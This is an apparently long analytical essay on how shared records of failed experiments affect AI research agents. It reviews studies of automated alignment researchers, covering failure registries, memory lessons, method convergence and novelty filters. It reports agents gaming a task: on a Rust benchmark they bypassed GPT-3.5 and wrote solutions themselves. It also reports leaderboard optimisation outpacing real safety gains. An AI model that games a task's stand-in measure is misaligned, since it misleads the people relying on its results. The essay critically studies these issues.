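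The experiment with gene names gives some idea of how easily a false entry could persuade an agent. The reversed data misdescribed real cells, yet agents followed them in 93% of runs when codes replaced the gene names and the agents could not rely on memory. When the real names were visible, prior knowledge protected the agents more often. New alignment results are more like the coded genes, because a model has no memory of an experiment that nobody has published. Agents are therefore least able to notice a wrong entry when it covers new results, which is also where a registry is most useful.

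The agent's own scepticism is therefore a poor safeguard, and so is a contributor's name if models give names little weight. Maintainers need to check entries before they reach the agent. They can limit who may add entries, require a link to the raw results, and have a separate agent rerun a small version of the experiment, as Liu and colleagues propose for their packages.

Entries that advise against a method should get the strictest checks, because agents that believe a false report of failure won't run the experiment that would expose the error. A false report of success is easier to catch, since the next agent to try the method will probably find that it doesn't work. A reasonable rule would be to show a reported failure as a warning at first, and to count it as a reason to skip the method only after a second, independent run has failed under the same conditions.

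## Does a record of failed attempts help the next agent or confine it?

A record of failed attempts can both help and confine the next agent. In the most direct test so far, Liu and colleagues found that agents with a record of earlier failures got started faster than agents without one, but sometimes finished with a worse result. The test used machine-learning engineering tasks, not alignment research, and had so few runs that luck could explain part of the pattern.

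### What failure costs

Liu and colleagues added up the cost of 24,008 agent runs published by METR and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the $63,483 total. A run failed if it missed the target score for its task. Only 31.6% of runs failed, so the average failure cost far more than the average success.

The main text describes all of these as RE-Bench runs, but the appendix shows that they cover 228 tasks of very different difficulty. Agents missed the target in 73.4% of RE-Bench runs and in 0.7% of runs on the easiest group of tasks. Because agents spend more and fail more often on hard tasks, much of the 90.2% reflects task difficulty. An agent that knew about every earlier failure would still have to make a long attempt at a hard problem.

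The breakdown by tokens is more informative. Runs that made no measurable improvement used 44.8% of all tokens, and runs that rediscovered a solution other agents had already found used another 14.4%. Only the 14.4% is clearly duplicated work, and a record of successes would prevent it better than a record of failures. A failure record would reduce how often agents in the larger group repeat the same dead end, but Liu and colleagues don't report that number. The totals are also rough, because the average lengths they give for failed and successful runs would put failed runs at about 80% of tokens, not the 59.2% that the two groups add up to.

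### Eight hours with and without the failures

Liu and colleagues used five of RE-Bench's seven tasks to test whether a failure record helps the next agent. For each task, a "paper agent" got a paper-style account of the official solution, written by a language model. A "record agent" got the research package, which covered the same method and also listed what earlier agents had tried. Both started from the official code, had a scoring script, and were told to beat the official score. Each run was limited to eight hours and $50 of model use, without web search.

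The failures came from METR's logs of 18 to 22 earlier runs per task. A model read each log in full and wrote down the dead ends, partial successes and lessons. The software then removed every attempt that had beaten the official score, so the agent given the record couldn't copy a winning answer.

| Task | Ahead under Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ahead under Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a running-total program on a graphics processor | Paper agent | Record agent, 0.27 to 0.64 (lower is better) |
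| Train a language model without several standard components | Paper agent, 0.69 to 1.02 (lower is better) | Record agent, 0.73 to 1.03 |
| Repair a model with a scrambled table of word representations | Record agent | Not run |
| Train a small model to be a better chatbot | Record agent | Not run |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve 165 programming problems in Rust | Record agent | Not run |

Liu and colleagues judge that under Sonnet 4.6 the record agent made a useful first move earlier on all five tasks. It saved the most time on the Rust task. In one of the logs for that task, an earlier agent had bypassed GPT-3.5 on problems it recognised and supplied its own solutions. That attempt scored below the target, so a plain list would have recorded it as a failure. The model that compiled the record identified the idea as underexplored and found that changing the prompts had never got far. Within ten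 minutes, the record agent was planning its own library of solutions. The paper agent spent more than six hours on prompts before it found the same trick, and it eventually solved 68 problems. The record agent had reached 78 about three hours earlier.

However, the task was to get GPT-3.5 to write the programs, and both agents ended up writing many of them themselves. The record had passed on a way around the task. Alignment researchers often rely on stand-in measures that an agent can exploit, so a shared record could spread exploits as efficiently as good ideas.

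The gains on the other two tasks are less clear. On the scrambled table, the paper agent tried to recover the original order, gave up when its method found only 43 distinct positions out of 50,257, and tried again five and a half hours later. The record agent, whose files warned against related methods, never tried. Even so, the two were almost level after three hours, at 0.250 and 0.246.

On the chatbot task, the judge model sometimes picked an empty answer as the winner, and training on those winners taught the chatbot to produce more empty answers. Even though the record contained a fix, discarding any winner with fewer than three letters, the record agent's first scored version still dropped from about 0.6 to 0.126 because of this fault.

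### Why the record agent fell behind

On the running-total task, the record agent used designs from the record and had a score within 11 minutes, while the paper agent took 37. The program adds up 100 million whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits. The scoring script only uses values from −10 to 9, which fit in 8 bits. After about 48 minutes, the paper agent noticed this and compressed the input. This and another design change cut the data moving through memory from about 2 gigabytes to half a gigabyte, and the paper agent pulled ahead.

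This compression was not in the record. The agent with the record thought of 8-bit storage once, at about 40 minutes, but didn't try it. It kept to the recommended design, treated the best recorded score as an upper limit, and spent the later hours fixing errors.

On the language-model task, the record agent tried too many architectures. It built at least six, including alternatives that the record recommended, and none beat the simplest one. The paper agent chose one variation within half an hour and tuned it for the rest of the eight hours. The record's recommendations came from runs by an older Claude model, and Liu and colleagues suggest they were out of date.

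With the weaker Sonnet 4.5, the record agent won both of these tasks. On the running-total task, neither agent redesigned the program. The record agent found a better range for one setting after reading the earlier attempts, while the paper agent tried only unsuitable values and never improved on the official code. On the language-model task, the record agent treated the alternative architectures as backups and spent about seven hours improving one model. Liu and colleagues conclude that a record is more useful when it contains ideas the agent couldn't have found alone.

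That explanation is plausible, but each agent had only one run per task and model. The experiment has seven pairs of runs, five under Sonnet 4.6 and two under Sonnet 4.5. If the record made no difference, the record agent would still win at least three of five tasks half the time. The claim about the weaker model rests on two pairs, both from tasks that the record agent lost under Sonnet 4.6, so it isn't clear whether Sonnet 4.5 would also gain from the record on the other three tasks.

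The faster start is better evidence, since an agent would lead on all five tasks by luck only about 3% of the time. However, Liu and colleagues identified the useful first moves by reading the logs afterwards, which leaves room for judgement. They also left out two tasks, reasonably, because the earlier logs had few or no informative failures. But in a run on one of these tasks, included in their session log, the agent without the record won by 0.806 to 0.644. Counting that run would bring the tally to three wins each.

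Two features of the set-up probably gave the record more influence than it would normally have. Every 15 turns, the software reminded agents to go back to the folders of failures and evidence, which only the record agent had. The time limit also varied, because the record agent got a second session on the Rust task and the paper agent got one on the chatbot task.

The other feature is the filter that removed winning attempts. On several tasks, the record agent noted that no earlier run had beaten the official score and planned around that, but the filter would have removed any run that had. In the language-model task, one entry even described a method as the only one of its type that had beaten the official score in an earlier run. If a record leaves out some attempts, this should be stated next to its best score, or agents will mistake that score for the best possible.

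### Agents with memories of failure

Several other studies give agents memories of their own past runs. Their tasks are games, household simulations and customer-service software, which are even further from alignment research, but some of the studies repeat their comparisons more often.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, had a model turn each past run into up to three short lessons, then gave the lessons to agents facing new tasks. They compared several memory systems and examined 355 cases in which an agent failed with memory after solving the same task three times out of three without it. A model judge traced 52% of these failures to a lesson the agent had followed. In 20% of the 355 cases the lesson was wrong, and in another 12% it was right but didn't apply to the task.

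In a crafting game and a simulated science laboratory, agents scored higher with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone. But they also failed more of the tasks that they could normally solve, 9.3% in the game and 9.4% in the laboratory. When the agents could open the original run behind each lesson, these rates fell to 7.1% and 8.9%, though the improvement in the laboratory is too small to mean much. Across all the tests, agents with access to the runs averaged 90.2 points, compared with 87.0 with the lessons alone and 79.5 with no memory.

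Lee and colleagues also ran the agent again with no memory, and it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. A single pair of runs isn't enough to distinguish that kind of variation from the effect of a record, so Liu and colleagues' experiment needed this control.

In the crafting game, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that works. An agent with only the lessons followed this one and failed, while an agent that could open the original runs found a successful one, corrected the lesson and completed the task. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes a similar case in a gem-combining game. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 combined jade with opal and got slag. Its notes for a later round told it never to attempt any combination at the two higher levels, though it had tested almost none of them. Its score then stayed at 83.

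A record can also fail by giving the wrong cause. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) had agents retry visual puzzles that they had lost by running out of free holes. In all 24 summaries, the agents blamed something else, such as a click that hadn't registered, and in 15 they told the next attempt to carry on from the failed one. None of the 126 retries succeeded, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end, even when the agent had the full history. The full history didn't make up for the missing diagnosis. Because no summary gave the right cause, the result doesn't show that a correct one would have helped, and the puzzles may have been too hard.

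Sometimes the record is wrong about whether an attempt failed. In *From Language to Action*, a 2026 robot-planning study, the agents labelled their own runs as successes or failures, and memory had no consistent effect. The researchers suspect that some of the labels were wrong.

Designers of memory systems have tried two safeguards that a registry could borrow. *DAEDALUS* (2026) keeps a lesson only after it has turned a failure into repeated success. A lesson that says "don't do this" can pass that test only if it leads the agent to do something else that works, so the test would favour entries that name an alternative. The system in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) stores the runs and their outcomes, writes guidance from them for the current task, and then discards the guidance. An alignment registry that did the same would keep the raw experiments permanently and treat every lesson as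 a temporary reading of them. This would take more computation, since a model has to read the experiments each time.

### What a failure entry needs to contain

The dead-end entries in Liu and colleagues' packages are a good start, but the field for how an attempt failed tends to mix what happened with why. Their entry about trimming the code folder, for example, puts the measured accuracy in the same field as a theory about its cause. The measurement will still be true if the theory turns out to be wrong, so the two need separate fields. The studies above suggest the following fields:

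- **Hypothesis.** The specific thing that the researcher expected to work, and compared with what. "Combining jade with opal will make a better gem" doesn't rule out other combinations.
- **Result.** The measurement, who or what judged it a failure, and how many runs it rests on. Losing to a rival method, running out of money and hitting a software fault are all different outcomes.
- **Conditions.** The data, settings and budget. One entry in the scrambled-table record noted that 19 earlier runs, with 4 million tokens each, never got as far as building the official solution. This shows only that the solution is hard to reach on that budget.
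- **Model and date.** In alignment research, this means the model under study and, if an agent did the work, the model behind the agent. A training method may fail on one model and work on the next, and a weak agent may have carried out a good idea badly.
- **Suspected cause.** The best explanation, marked as a guess unless an experiment has tested it.
- **Try again if.** A change that would make the old result a poor guide, such as a larger budget, a different model or a fix for the suspected cause.
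- **Source.** A link to the original run, so that an agent can check the lesson as in Lee and colleagues' system.

"Try again if" is the field most likely to prevent confinement, because it gives the agent a reason to set the entry aside. It's also the hardest to fill in, because the researcher has to imagine how they might be wrong. A vague condition such as "if models improve" is nearly useless because it will always hold. A good condition can be checked by the agent before it starts work.

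### One failure written two ways

A well-known negative result from alignment research, on sparse autoencoders, shows how much the extra fields matter. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for readable concepts inside a language model.

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so people can't easily read the list. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which only a few entries are active at a time. If x is the original list, the network computes the longer list f from x, and then uses f to rebuild an approximation x̂. Training tries to minimise

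‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active entries in f)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few entries. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each entry will come to stand for one concept, such as a request for something harmful.

In 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, a study of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They tested whether SAE entries helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including types of prompt that the detector hadn't seen in training. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the original activations, did better. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team gave SAE research a lower priority, but still found SAEs helpful for spotting flaws in datasets.

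As a bare verdict, the entry might be:

- Approach: sparse autoencoders.
- Outcome: failed. Google DeepMind tested them on practical tasks and moved on.
- Lesson: use linear probes.

With its scope, it would look more like this:

- Hypothesis: a classifier that uses sparse autoencoder entries will detect harmful intent better than a linear probe, especially on unfamiliar types of prompt.
- Result: the linear probe did better. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap.
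- Conditions: one type of task, with labelled examples available to train the probe.
- Model and date: Gemma 2, an open Google model; March 2025.
- Suspected cause (a guess): autoencoders trained on general text lack some of the concepts that matter in chat. This can't be the whole cause, because the gap remained after training on chat data.
- Not tested here: finding concepts that nobody has labelled.
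- Try again if: there are no labelled examples to train a probe on, or a new type of autoencoder preserves more of the original activations.
- Source: Smith and colleagues (2025). Their decision to work on other things is a judgement about priorities, not a further result.

An agent building a detector for harmful prompts would try a linear probe first after reading either version, and both would save it the same wasted effort. Another agent might suspect a model of hiding something but not know what to look for. It has no labelled examples, so it can't train a probe. The bare verdict would steer it away from a tool made for roughly this situation, while the scoped entry would show that the negative result doesn't cover its case.

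Shortening a source can easily remove the limits on its findings. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists the post under Google DeepMind by its title, which includes both "On Downstream Tasks" and "Deprioritising SAE Research". An agent that reads only the title could mistake the team's change of priorities for a judgment on the whole method, and this mistake would be more likely if a summary dropped "on downstream tasks".

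### Should agents see every failure?

Liu and colleagues suggest marking each entry with the class of model that produced it, so that a stronger agent can discount lessons that no longer apply. They also raise the possibility of hiding parts of the record from capable agents. They didn't test either idea.

Marking entries takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is more useful for some entries than others. A finding that a method recovered 43 distinct positions out of 50,257 is a fact about the method and is just as useful to a stronger agent, but a record that no agent has beaten a certain score mostly reflects the agents so far. A label might not be enough, because models in earlier tests gave little weight to the names attached to a source, and an agent may not know how it compares with an older model. The field should probably include a plain instruction, such as "written by a weaker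 model; treat the ranking of methods as out of date".

Hiding is more reliable because an agent can't fixate on something it never sees. It also brings back the problem that the record was meant to solve, since agents will repeat the failures they can't see. How much this matters depends mostly on what the repeat would cost. Let p be the chance that the old verdict is wrong for this agent, v the value of finding that out, and c the cost of another attempt. Trying again makes sense when

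p × v > c

Suppose a retry has a 10% chance of success (p), and a success would be worth as much as a whole eight-hour run (v). Then p × v is 0.8 hours, so an idea that takes half an hour to test is worth another try, while one that takes six hours isn't. The record should therefore strongly discourage agents from repeating slow tests but leave them free to repeat quick ones. On the running-total task, it would have been better to hide the best recorded score, because it discouraged exploration and saved no work.

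Some agents on a team could work with the full record while others start with only the task, and the two groups could compare results halfway through. The agents with the record would start quickly, and the others would have a chance to find ideas like the 8-bit compression. This could also reduce convergence, the tendency of parallel agents to settle on the same few methods. A simpler version has each agent write down its own ideas before it opens the record.

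A larger version of Liu and colleagues' experiment could compare these options by giving agents no record, bare verdicts, scoped entries, or scoped entries without the best scores. Running each condition ten times on each of the five tasks would take 200 runs. At $50 a run, model use would cost at most $10,000, plus GPU time.

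## What steered the automated alignment researchers in Anthropic's experiments?

Two studies of Claude agents doing alignment research come closer than the tests described so far to showing how shared records affect such work. In both, teams of agents tried to raise a numerical score and posted their results to a common forum. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues compared a team whose agents started from different vague suggestions with a team whose agents all got the same prompt. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the shared record, started some teams from human researchers' ideas, and made other teams drop proposals that a judge found too predictable. Different starting points helped a lot in the April study but not at all in the August one.

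### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues studied a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak model (the teacher) labels examples, a stronger model (the student) learns from those labels, and the researcher looks for a training method that lets the student outperform the teacher. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model about eight times as large. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

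The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), compares three results on held-out questions:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct labels. Hypothetically, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 65% of the time has a PGR of 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could send answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test questions.

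During development, Wen and colleagues tried three ways of giving agents access to each other's findings:

- a database that agents searched by keyword
- a remote search tool that was meant to let agents search in more depth
- a copy of every finding in each agent's own workspace

The local copies worked best. Agents with the search tool mostly typed keyword-like queries anyway, while agents with local files could browse and find results they wouldn't have known to look for. Wen and colleagues didn't validate this at full scale, but alignment work has produced little other evidence about how agents find entries. A registry small enough to copy into the workspace should probably offer local copies as well as search.

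### Nine directions or one prompt

When all nine agents started without separate directions, they soon settled on a few methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. They still reached almost triple the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. When each agent had a different starting point, the team improved faster and finished with a higher score. The starting points were deliberately vague. In the two examples in Anthropic's summary, one agent got a suggestion to use interpretability tools, which look inside a model, and another got one to reweight the training data.

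To measure how widely the agents were searching, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, ensembles or self-training. At each step of the run, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of active agents working in family i. If all nine agents work in the same family, H is 0. If they split five and four between two families, H is about 1 bit, and if each works in a different family, H is about 3.2 bits. Entropy fell quickly in the team without separate directions, while the team with them stayed spread across families.

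Each condition had only one team. Wen and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals for entropy by resampling individual agents, but agents that read each other's findings aren't independent. If one agent makes a lucky discovery early, the whole team benefits. The difference in final scores is large, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it, but nobody can say how much it explains without more teams.

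In development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of concrete research ideas in advance, and agents given these ideas improved much more slowly than agents given vague directions. The pool leaned heavily toward self-training, so the ideas had already converged before the agents started. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that committed to them kept using computing time on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have moved it elsewhere.

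Some of the assigned directions succeeded even though the researchers had expected them to fail. This is a reason to assign directions broadly instead of letting experts narrow the list first. Other directions, including reinforcement learning, mostly failed. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because the models were small, so an entry on these failures would need to name the models.

### Did the April methods work elsewhere?

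Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on two new tasks, judging mathematical answers and judging code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's answers before any training, and those were much less accurate on code.

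Wen and colleagues tested one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The method estimates how reliable each weak label is, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and corrects the labels before training. On the production data, those preferences were too faint to correct much. The team asked for them only as a forced choice between A and B, and thinks a better way of asking might have worked.

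Anthropic's summary describes the method that didn't transfer as the agents' most effective one, but the technical account lists it as one of the top performers, with a PGR of 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The null result therefore leaves open whether the best method would have transferred.

In August, Chen and colleagues avoided the transfer problem by letting an agent search on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising for that same audit, so the 65% is likely an overestimate. Still, searching on the production model seems more promising than hoping that a method found on a small model will transfer.

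### Ten failures and a shared survey

The main August experiments covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking. Each team of five agents had up to 48 hours to work on one failure, and its score came from three to five benchmarks. The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed, so it isn't comparable with PGR, whose ceiling in April was what the strong model could achieve with correct labels. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

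The four librarian agents that wrote the shared survey divided the literature between them. One covered general safety training, one covered methods for the failure in question, one covered its causes and the pitfalls in measuring it, and one covered recent work nearby. Each read the existing entries before adding its own, so as to avoid duplicates. The entry on using a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher had these fields:

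- **Method:** training the model to match the frozen copy's outputs.
- **Category and relevance:** "mechanism"; high.
- **Summary and intuition:** a model forgets general skills when training moves it far from its original behaviour, and a teacher close to the original prevents this.
- **Core mechanism:** the model writes a response and the teacher scores each token of it.
- **Reproduction recipe:** four ordered steps, with the learning rate and other settings.
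- **Applicability:** useful for a model of about two billion parameters whose general ability has fallen close to the permitted minimum. Adding more ordinary examples can win some of it back cheaply.
- **Source:** two papers and a post from the company Thinking Machines Lab.

This entry is easy to act on because the recipe can be run as it stands and the applicability line describes a situation that an agent could recognise from its own scores. The entry is less helpful for deciding whether to believe it, because the published example has no field for whether anyone checked it or for what happened when an agent on the team tried the method.

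That information went to the forum and the leaderboard, where colleagues could find the best-scoring code and extend it instead of writing their own. A team had a survey of recommendations from the literature and, separately, a growing record of its own attempts.

Wen and colleagues give a reason for such a record to hold more than scores. In their development runs, they compared agents that chose their own next step with an evolutionary search, a program that keeps and varies ideas according to their scores. If training went wrong for a technical reason, such as numerical instability, the search might abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent could read the training logs, fix the setting and rerun the experiment. A leaderboard alone would give the next agent only scores, which is all the evolutionary search had.

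### Removing the survey, the forum and the web

Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy experiment with parts of the system missing. They compared the best score after 150 scored methods, and their chart shows which parts each run had:

| Web access | Survey | Forum and leaderboard | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |

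Chen and colleagues report that removing the forum lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. The starting scores differ because the forum test starts from the complete system, while the survey test starts from a system without web access. The survey test excluded web access because agents with a search engine could have looked up the same papers themselves. Its baseline agents still had a survey written before the run, so they benefited from earlier web searches.

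Agents without web access had the highest score in the table. Chen and colleagues describe this as no detectable loss, but taken at face value, web access lowered the score by 6.1 points, almost exactly as much as the forum raised it. It would be odd to dismiss one of these effects as noise and believe the other. The survey's effect is also less certain than it looks, because agents with neither the web nor the survey scored only 2.6 points below the complete system.

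Each row is a single run. Chen and colleagues say that scores varied more between repeats of the same condition than between conditions, so they call the ordering suggestive, though even that may overstate the evidence. The test also couldn't separate the effects of the forum and the leaderboard, because removing one removed the other. A team that shares findings without ranking them might behave quite differently.

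It is still plausible that a survey and a forum help, and these are among the very few experiments that remove a record from agents doing alignment research. But supporters of a registry shouldn't cite the nine points as a measured benefit.

### Why did the agents choose the same methods?

For each failure, the agents mostly proposed variations on one training method. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a recipe published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly direct preference optimisation. Chen and colleagues report that the leading method accounted for at least 88% of proposals for seven of the ten failures, and between 51% and 61% for the other three.

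Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature, which fits models' preference for citing well-known papers. But the rules of the experiment also narrowed the choice. The limit on training time made reinforcement learning impractical, and only two of the 1,601 proposed methods used it. The agents also couldn't use a stronger model as a teacher, so it isn't surprising that most relied on the small model's own outputs. To show that the survey caused the convergence, Chen and colleagues would have to compare the methods proposed with and without it, but they report only scores for those runs.

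The agents may also have chosen popular methods because they work. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could use. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, closed 4.5% of the gap, or 6.0% when they could use only public data. When they could also train the model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7%, and 84% of the methods that passed the ability check used this option. With no restriction they closed 26.4%. These are single runs on one failure, but the differences are much larger than those in the table above. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents also switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, once preference optimisation scored better.

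How much the agents converged depends on what counts as a method. The 98% and 95% come from sorting methods into five broad types of training. Chen and colleagues also sorted them into between seven and ten families for each failure and measured how evenly the agents used those families. Their measure, evenness, is the entropy of the families among 41 neighbouring proposals divided by its maximum, so it is 1 when the agents use every family equally. It stayed near 0.5 throughout the run, declining slightly. On reward hacking, all 44 proposals used the same broad type of training, yet Chen and colleagues list it among the three failures where agents kept exploring to the end. An agent can vary the data, filtering and safeguards a great deal without changing the basic training method.

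Chen and colleagues conclude that breadth of exploration doesn't correlate with performance, since evenness stayed flat while scores rose. This isn't a strong test, because they plot the best score so far, which can't fall and would rise whether or not breadth mattered. Teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run and gained the rest over the other three quarters, when most had settled on one approach.

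That last fifth may have done little to make the model safer. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for deception and for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes. On deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the top method 5.7, where lower is safer and the untrained model scored 7.5. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the top method 2.1, compared with 8.7 for the untrained model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that four methods on each of two failures are too few to settle the question. But if the pattern is general, an agent that copies the top method and refines it is improving its leaderboard score more than the model's safety.

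The choice of benchmarks had a clearer influence than any of the records. Chen and colleagues ran three teams on jailbreaks, each scored on a different single benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but its best method barely changed the average score on the benchmarks it hadn't seen. A similar test on prompt injection had a more mixed result. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the team was scored on, 2.0% and −11.9% on two others, and, according to their chart, 69.4% on a fourth. A registry entry that reports a score should therefore name both the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve on and the ones used to check the result.

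### Starting from a human researcher's idea

To find out whether people could steer the agents toward better methods, Chen and colleagues collected 30 proposals from 28 researchers. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on a proposal. The proposals covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one. However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

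Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs, each with one of these proposals printed in full in the briefing. They told the agents to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it if something else was clearly better after a fair try. Another 30 runs on the same failures, without a proposal, reached similar scores. But each failure had few runs, from seven of each kind on jailbreaks to one of each on power seeking, so a proposal could have helped on a particular failure without noticeably raising the average.

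Chen and colleagues point out that the result doesn't mean human ideas are useless to agents. Both groups read the same survey, which is full of ideas from human researchers. The proposals may also have given the agents little that they wouldn't have found anyway. On deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method share a core mechanism, training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure, and both cite the same earlier paper on this kind of training.

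In all 30 of these runs, the five agents on a team shared one idea. To see whether variety would help, Chen and colleagues ran a further test on jailbreaks with seven teams in each of three conditions: no human idea, one idea shared by all five agents, or a different idea for each agent. The teams without a human idea finished highest on average, though the differences were within the uncertainty.

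The varied ideas widened the search at first. Chen and colleagues sorted proposals into eight families of jailbreak defence and measured diversity over a window of eleven proposals. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to an even spread across nearly four families, and teams with one shared idea started at 1.5 bits, equivalent to nearly three. The advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals, or roughly four per agent. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, about the diversity of a window in which ten of the eleven proposals belong to one family.

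### Rejecting predictable proposals

Chen and colleagues also tried directly pushing the agents away from familiar methods. In new runs on sycophancy and power seeking, a Claude Sonnet 5 judge searched the literature and rated how surprising each proposal was, from 1 to 100. The judge considered how likely a researcher who knew the literature would be to come up with the method, and ignored whether it was likely to work. Only proposals rated above 60 went on to training. An agent whose proposal was rejected lost one turn and could try again any number of times.

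| | Sycophancy, usual rules | Sycophancy, with judge | Power seeking, usual rules | Power seeking, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating of the best method | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
| Gap closed on the benchmarks | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |
| Result in the automated audit | Safer than with the judge | Only just better than the untrained model | Less safe than with the judge | Much safer |

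The rise in surprise mostly confirms that the filter worked. The safety results are harder to interpret. On sycophancy, the surprising method scored higher on the benchmarks that the agents were optimising but did worse when an auditing model held new conversations with the resulting model. On power seeking, the benchmark scores were equal, and the surprising method did much better in the audit. Each comparison uses only one run per method. The 23% for sycophancy comes from the run that also represents the complete system in the table on web access and the forum. If that run did unusually badly by chance, the novelty judge and the removal of the web would both look better than they are.

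Even so, the results with the judge show that agents can move beyond familiar methods without scoring lower on the benchmark. A registry of earlier attempts could improve this kind of filter, because a judge that searches only published papers could rate an idea as original when other teams have already tried it and dropped it without publishing.

### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Much of the apparent conflict between the April and August results arises because the experiments tested different things. The April experiment tested variety by giving nine agents either different directions or none. The larger August experiment tested whether a human idea beats no idea, and every agent on a team shared the same idea. Only the August jailbreak teams with five different ideas resemble the April set-up, so the remaining disagreement is between one pair of teams in April and 21 teams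 that worked on a single failure in August.

The August result deserves more trust on sample size alone, since it comes from seven teams of each kind. But both results could be right, because the studies differ in several ways.

The first possible explanation for why the April team stayed diverse, while the variety in August lasted for only about 20 proposals, is how specific the guidance was. An agent can follow a vague direction such as "Use interpretability tools" for days, because it can combine that direction with almost anything that scores well. An agent given a detailed proposal may test it, see a colleague's method above it on the leaderboard, and move on, which the August instructions explicitly allowed. This explanation is also consistent with the April development runs, in which specific ideas did worse than vague directions, although Claude wrote those ideas and people wrote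 the August ones.

Chen and colleagues could test this cheaply by adding a fourth kind of jailbreak team, in which each agent gets its own vague direction. At their estimate of $4 an hour for each agent, running seven of these teams for the full 48 hours would cost at most $6,720 in model time, plus the cost of graphics processors. If the teams scored higher, the specific ideas were the problem. If they stayed diverse but scored no higher, variety probably matters less on jailbreaks than it did on weak-to-strong training.

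The tasks and the available literature also differed. In April, the published methods that the researchers tuned reached only 0.23, so an agent had a lot to gain by trying something else. On jailbreaks in August, the agents could start from established defences that worked fairly well, and teams of this kind closed 67% of the gap in the main experiment. The August teams also began with a shared survey, which Wen and colleagues don't list among the April agents' tools. Five agents who have read the same survey can turn to the same alternatives when their first idea works poorly. The novelty judge's results fit this explanation loosely, though they come from only two runs. The judge raised the benchmark score on sycophancy, where the usual methods had left most of the gap open, but not on power seeking, where they had done better.

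The working routine may also have mattered. Wen and colleagues let their agents work in any order, because fixed steps had hurt performance during development. The agents then ran quick, small checks of uncertain assumptions before committing to full training. In the August study, each cycle went from a written proposal to a full training run and a score. Unusual ideas often need a few rough trials before they work, while a well-known recipe may do well the first time. Scoring every idea on its first full attempt could therefore favour well-known recipes, whatever the agents started with. Neither study tested whether the routine had this effect.

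The difference in models is the least convincing explanation. The August agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the Opus 4.6 used in April, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may no longer need guidance from experienced researchers. That could be true of the quality of their ideas, but the later model didn't keep a team's search broad. Even the teams that started with five different human ideas ended up in one family of methods, so the designers of a registry meant to widen the search can't rely on better models to do it.

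## How must an open question be written for an agent to take it up?

Before an agent can work on an open question, it needs to know what result would settle the question and which results would only look like answers. The best evidence on this comes from mathematics, because a program can check a proof. Few alignment questions have a test that clear. The closest thing to a worked example is the briefing that Chen and colleagues wrote for their agents.

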